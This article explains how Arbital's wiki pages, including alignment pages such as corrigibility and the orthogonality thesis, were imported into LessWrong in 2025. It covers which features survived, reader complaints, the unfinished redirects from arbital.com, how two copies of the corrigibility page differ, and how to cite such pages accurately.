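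Some copies are meant for programs. StampyAI, a project that answers questions about AI safety, included Arbital in its large alignment research dataset. A later dataset, Kyle1668/labeled_alignment_discourse_v1 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, reuses the Arbital part. These datasets are convenient for searching or analysing many pages at once, but the viewer or the mirror is better for reading or citing a single page.

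## How the pages were moved into LessWrong, and how to cite them now

By 2025 several copies of Arbital were online, but nobody could correct the text in them. On 20 February 2025 the LessWrong team announced that it had imported the pages into LessWrong's own wiki, which users can edit. Anyone who cites an Arbital page now has to choose between a frozen copy and the LessWrong version, whose text may change.

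### The import

RobertM, a LessWrong developer and administrator, published the announcement with jimrandomh, Ben Pace and Ruby. The team had worked with MIRI, to which Andreev was handing Arbital's software and intellectual property in 2018. It is unclear from the announcement whether MIRI supplied the data, the permission or both. The import covered public content, so it presumably left out any private pages and unpublished drafts.

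The team preferred moving the text to keeping the old site running, partly because the search function was very hard to repair. According to *Proposal*, Habryka also wanted LessWrong to hold more writing that authors keep up to date, because a forum post usually reflects the moment it was written. Importing Arbital seemed "a natural time to do a final push" for that kind of writing.

A few weeks before the import, the team redesigned LessWrong's wiki pages, partly to find bugs and partly "to see how many people complained". The new pages looked much like LessWrong posts, with a table of contents that stayed visible. Until then, any page a user created was also a tag, a label for posts. Most Arbital pages made poor tags, so the team now let users create pages that were only wiki articles.

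### What happened to each feature

Five of Arbital's features work on LessWrong, for new pages as well as imported ones:

- Lenses are tabs above the text, and a writer can link directly to one of them.
- Summaries still pop up over links. LessWrong shows the first paragraph unless somebody has written one or more summaries for the page.
- Likes are public, as they were on Arbital, and do not change anyone's karma. They set the order of pages on the Concepts page, LessWrong's index of its wiki, which ranks each page by its best-liked lens. A page with 30 points and a lens with 50 therefore comes above a page with 40.
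- Claims came back through an older LessWrong feature for embedding predictions in a text. That feature had depended on software from another organisation, Ought, and new predictions had stopped when Ought withdrew it.
- Redlinks, the red links to pages nobody has written yet, work as before.

The team imported learning paths, prerequisites, relationships between pages and "page speeds" in a limited, read-only form. Readers can see them on the old pages but cannot add them to new ones. For example, the imported page on the orthogonality thesis lists the page on paperclip maximizers as a prerequisite. This listing appears in the copy on the Alignment Forum, a sister site that shares LessWrong's wiki.

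The team said it had moved "a decent chunk" of Arbital's features and published no list of the rest. The announcement doesn't mention the record Arbital kept of what each reader had understood. Arbital used that record to choose the pages in a learning path, which is a fixed sequence without it.

At least some pages kept their comments when they moved to LessWrong. LessWrong's discussion page for the orthogonality thesis has the old Arbital exchanges with Geraschenko and Christiano, along with notes from an older LessWrong wiki. In a May 2016 wiki note, a reader complained that LessWrong's article on the thesis made no sense by itself and suggested sending people to Arbital's page instead of fixing the article.

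The import also introduced some errors. Some mathematical notation on the orthogonality page did not convert correctly, so it is safer to check a formula against a frozen copy before quoting it. A user also found that imported pages did not appear in searches for a tag to add to a post until somebody edited them on LessWrong. Adding a space at the end of a paragraph was enough to fix this.

### Lenses and the readers' complaints

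When a reader asked what lenses were for, Habryka answered that every wiki has to decide which edits to accept. Someone who knows a subject well may think they could write a much better article than Wikipedia's, but rewriting it takes a lot of work, and the previous editor will probably want the old version back. With lenses, the newcomer can write a separate version, which can be placed first if readers like it better. Habryka also thought that wiki articles tend to read as if a committee had written them, and that lenses leave more room for individual authors.

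Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Proposal* that wikis allowing several versions of an article usually have too few editors to fill them, so authors abandon their versions and the whole wiki fails. Branwen gave Arbital as an example, and knew of no wiki that had really succeeded without a single agreed text. *Proposal* instead suggested a shared article with signed entries below it, each of which only its author could edit.

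Habryka's argument applies well to cases where two people want to write the same page, but Arbital rarely had that problem because it was short of writers. Habryka partly conceded this in a footnote, saying that a wiki first has to solve the problem of whether anyone cares about it. The 2019 guess that Arbital's features had added little to its text is another reason to doubt the argument. Still, the import needed lenses whether or not anyone writes new ones, because Arbital had kept some of its best text in them, including the dialogue on Solomonoff induction.

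Readers mostly welcomed the import, but several had trouble with the new pages. One found the Concepts page an awkward mix of articles and tags. The "Rationality Quotes" tag, used on 136 posts, had no likes and so took many clicks to reach. The reader suggested scoring each page by (likes + 10) × (tagged posts + 10), which would give Rationality Quotes 1,460 and an article with 50 likes and no tagged posts 600. A member of the team preferred to let people's judgements decide, though much of the ranking at that point came from this person and Ben Pace, who had gone through the pages together.

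Another reader wanted to dispute an argument in an imported article. When they clicked "comment", the article disappeared and an invitation to discuss the wikitag and propose changes came up. Someone, apparently from the team, replied that the wording did put too much emphasis on proposing changes, but that comments should be less prominent on wiki pages because many go out of date. That policy is reasonable for an encyclopedia, but some Arbital comments are corrections that nobody ever made in the text.

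### Who may change the text, and where to start reading

LessWrong invites edits to the imported pages, especially to stubs, redlinks and other unfinished parts. The team said it would set "a substantially higher bar" for changes to high-quality pages, especially those written in a single author's voice. It did not define the bar or say who would apply it. Someone who disagrees with such a page can add a lens without changing the author's text.

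One minute after the announcement, Ruby and RobertM published the reading list "Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles" as a wiki page and as a post that LessWrong labels a static copy of that page. The team first picked about twenty pages that it found engaging and valuable, and the finished list has two tiers of 19 entries each. The order reflects the team's taste and the opinions of paid test readers. Someone who starts at the top should not miss any major prerequisites.

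According to a footnote in LessWrong's list, neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI has endorsed the selection or the order. The list's title is also misleading about the contents. The list includes pages on uncountability, the axiom of choice and category theory, which are not about alignment, and its introduction names Soares and Christiano among Arbital's authors. The introduction also praises the guide to logarithms, which is not on the list.

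The one-line descriptions are useful for choosing what to read, but a writer should not quote them as definitions. For example, the list describes utility indifference as a proposed solution to the "hard problem of corrigibility". The corrigibility page describes it only as an approach to corrigibility "in specific regards" and treats the hard problem as a separate one.

### The redirects from arbital.com

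The team promised to redirect arbital.com links to the matching LessWrong pages once Yudkowsky approved. It warned that getting his approval might require substantial changes to the new features, and hoped to finish "within a few weeks".

LessWrong does not seem to have announced that the redirects were working. In July 2026 the announcement still included the promise to add them, which is weak evidence that they were not working, because people seldom update old announcements. The comment calling Arbital "largely broken" is better evidence, because a reader who had followed a working redirect would probably not have written it. It appeared under a post from the end of September 2025, seven months after the import. The one small sign of a change is that the word "Arbital" in Habryka's remark in *Proposal* links to an address within LessWrong's own domain. That address could be a new home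 for the old site or a step in a redirect, and the link alone does not show which.

LessWrong has most of what it would need to redirect old Arbital links. The Alignment Forum opens the corrigibility page at an address with its Arbital ID, and the orthogonality page opens under both its ID, 1y, and its alias. A server could therefore match most old links by copying the last part of the address. Lenses are harder because an old link to one has the lens's ID in an extra piece at the end. At least one link in an Arbital comment has a 19-digit number there instead. If a redirect ignored that piece, a link to the Solomonoff dialogue would open the very short main page. Replacing old links by hand is safer until somebody confirms how the redirects treat IDs, aliases and lenses.

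### Two copies of the corrigibility page

The corrigibility page is a good page for checking what the import changed. GreaterWrong's viewer has the frozen text. Mateusz Bagiński last edited LessWrong's copy on 23 March 2025, and it then stayed unchanged for about a year.

The two texts are almost identical. Arbital's page, as shown in the viewer, has "could be investigate" in a suggestion about using a chess program, where LessWrong has "could be investigated". LessWrong's copy still has the placeholder on utility indifference and the three misplaced entries, the kinds of gaps that the team had invited people to fill.

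The material around the article changed more. The viewer gives AI alignment as the parent page and lists nine child pages below the article, followed by two old comments, one of which is the correction to the account of utility indifference. On LessWrong the page is also a tag, and more than a hundred posts appear below Arbital's text. They run from "Cake, or death!", which Stuart Armstrong published in October 2012, to posts from March 2026. The list includes later criticism, such as a November 2025 post by Max Harms on serious flaws in Harms's own proposal. It is not selective, though, and also includes a post called "Untitled Draft".

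LessWrong had a tag page on corrigibility before the import. Its text, by Herd, Yaakov T and Pace (2020), took its opening definition almost word for word from Arbital. By November 2023 it also explained that the word has a broader sense, something like a helpful agent, and referred to Christiano. The old tag address now leads to the imported article, which does not explain the broader sense, though Christiano's post is still among those tagged.

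Somebody has since added a clause to the article's sentence about achieving "total corrigibility everywhere". In the Alignment Forum's later copy, the sentence specifies that this includes the correction mechanism itself, that the AI must not manipulate the people correcting it, and that correction has to survive when the AI modifies itself. The clause was probably added after mid-March 2026, since a copy that already lists posts from that month still shows Bagiński's edit as the latest. It is a sensible clarification, but quoting it as Arbital's view from 2016 or 2017 would be wrong.

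The history in LessWrong's wiki also includes an older version in which a corrigible agent "preserves its corrigibility" when it builds other agents or modifies itself. An editor later replaced that sentence with the passage about a stronger form of corrigibility.

The table gives the end of the page's address on each site. On GreaterWrong and obormot.net, the site's name begins with "arbital."

| Site | End of the address | Text | Can users edit it? |
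|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | /p/45 or /p/corrigibility | The original, if it loads | Not since login failed |
| GreaterWrong viewer | /p/45 or /p/corrigibility | Frozen, probably from 2019 | No |
| obormot.net mirror | /page/corrigibility.html, if it keeps emmab's file names | Frozen, from 2019 | No |
| LessWrong | /w/45, and the older tag address | Current, with tagged posts | Yes |

GreaterWrong shows the frozen Arbital page in its Arbital viewer and LessWrong's editable version on its ordinary pages. This makes it easy to cite the wrong one, and a citation such as "Corrigibility, on GreaterWrong" could mean either.

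### How to cite a page

1. Identify the page by its title and ID, and the lens as well if there is one. People can change a title or an alias, and a link without the lens may lead to a different text.

2. Choose the frozen copy to show what Arbital's authors wrote, or LessWrong's copy to refer to the text as it now stands. This avoids crediting the original author with a later user's words. The frozen copies can also be too old. The history of Arbital's orthogonality page records an edit by Rob Bensinger in June 2022 and one by Yudkowsky on 19 November 2023, and a copy from 2019 has neither. For text from between 2019 and the import, use the matching revision in LessWrong's history.

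3. Find the author in the revision history. The name at the top may belong to the last person who fixed a typo. The stored record of Arbital's page about itself, which Andreev created, lists eight contributors. If the history does not settle who wrote the passage, "Arbital contributors" is better than a guess.

4. Give the date of the revision. The date of the import would make a remark from 2016 look like an opinion from 2025, and "n.d." hides a date that the history usually supplies. The date of a scrape is no substitute either. emmab released the second scrape in June 2019, but the GitHub files include proposed edits from 23 September 2019, so emmab must have downloaded at least some of the data again later.

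5. Save a snapshot of the exact copy, open it to check that the text appears, and add its address to the citation. Otherwise a later edit to LessWrong's page, or the loss of a mirror, could leave readers unable to find the words.

A citation of LessWrong's spring 2025 text could read: Arbital contributors, "Corrigibility", Arbital page 45, LessWrong revision of 23 March 2025, followed by the address of the snapshot. A citation of the frozen text would name the GreaterWrong Arbital viewer and the date of the last edit before the copy. The mirror at obormot.net may show that date at the top of the page.
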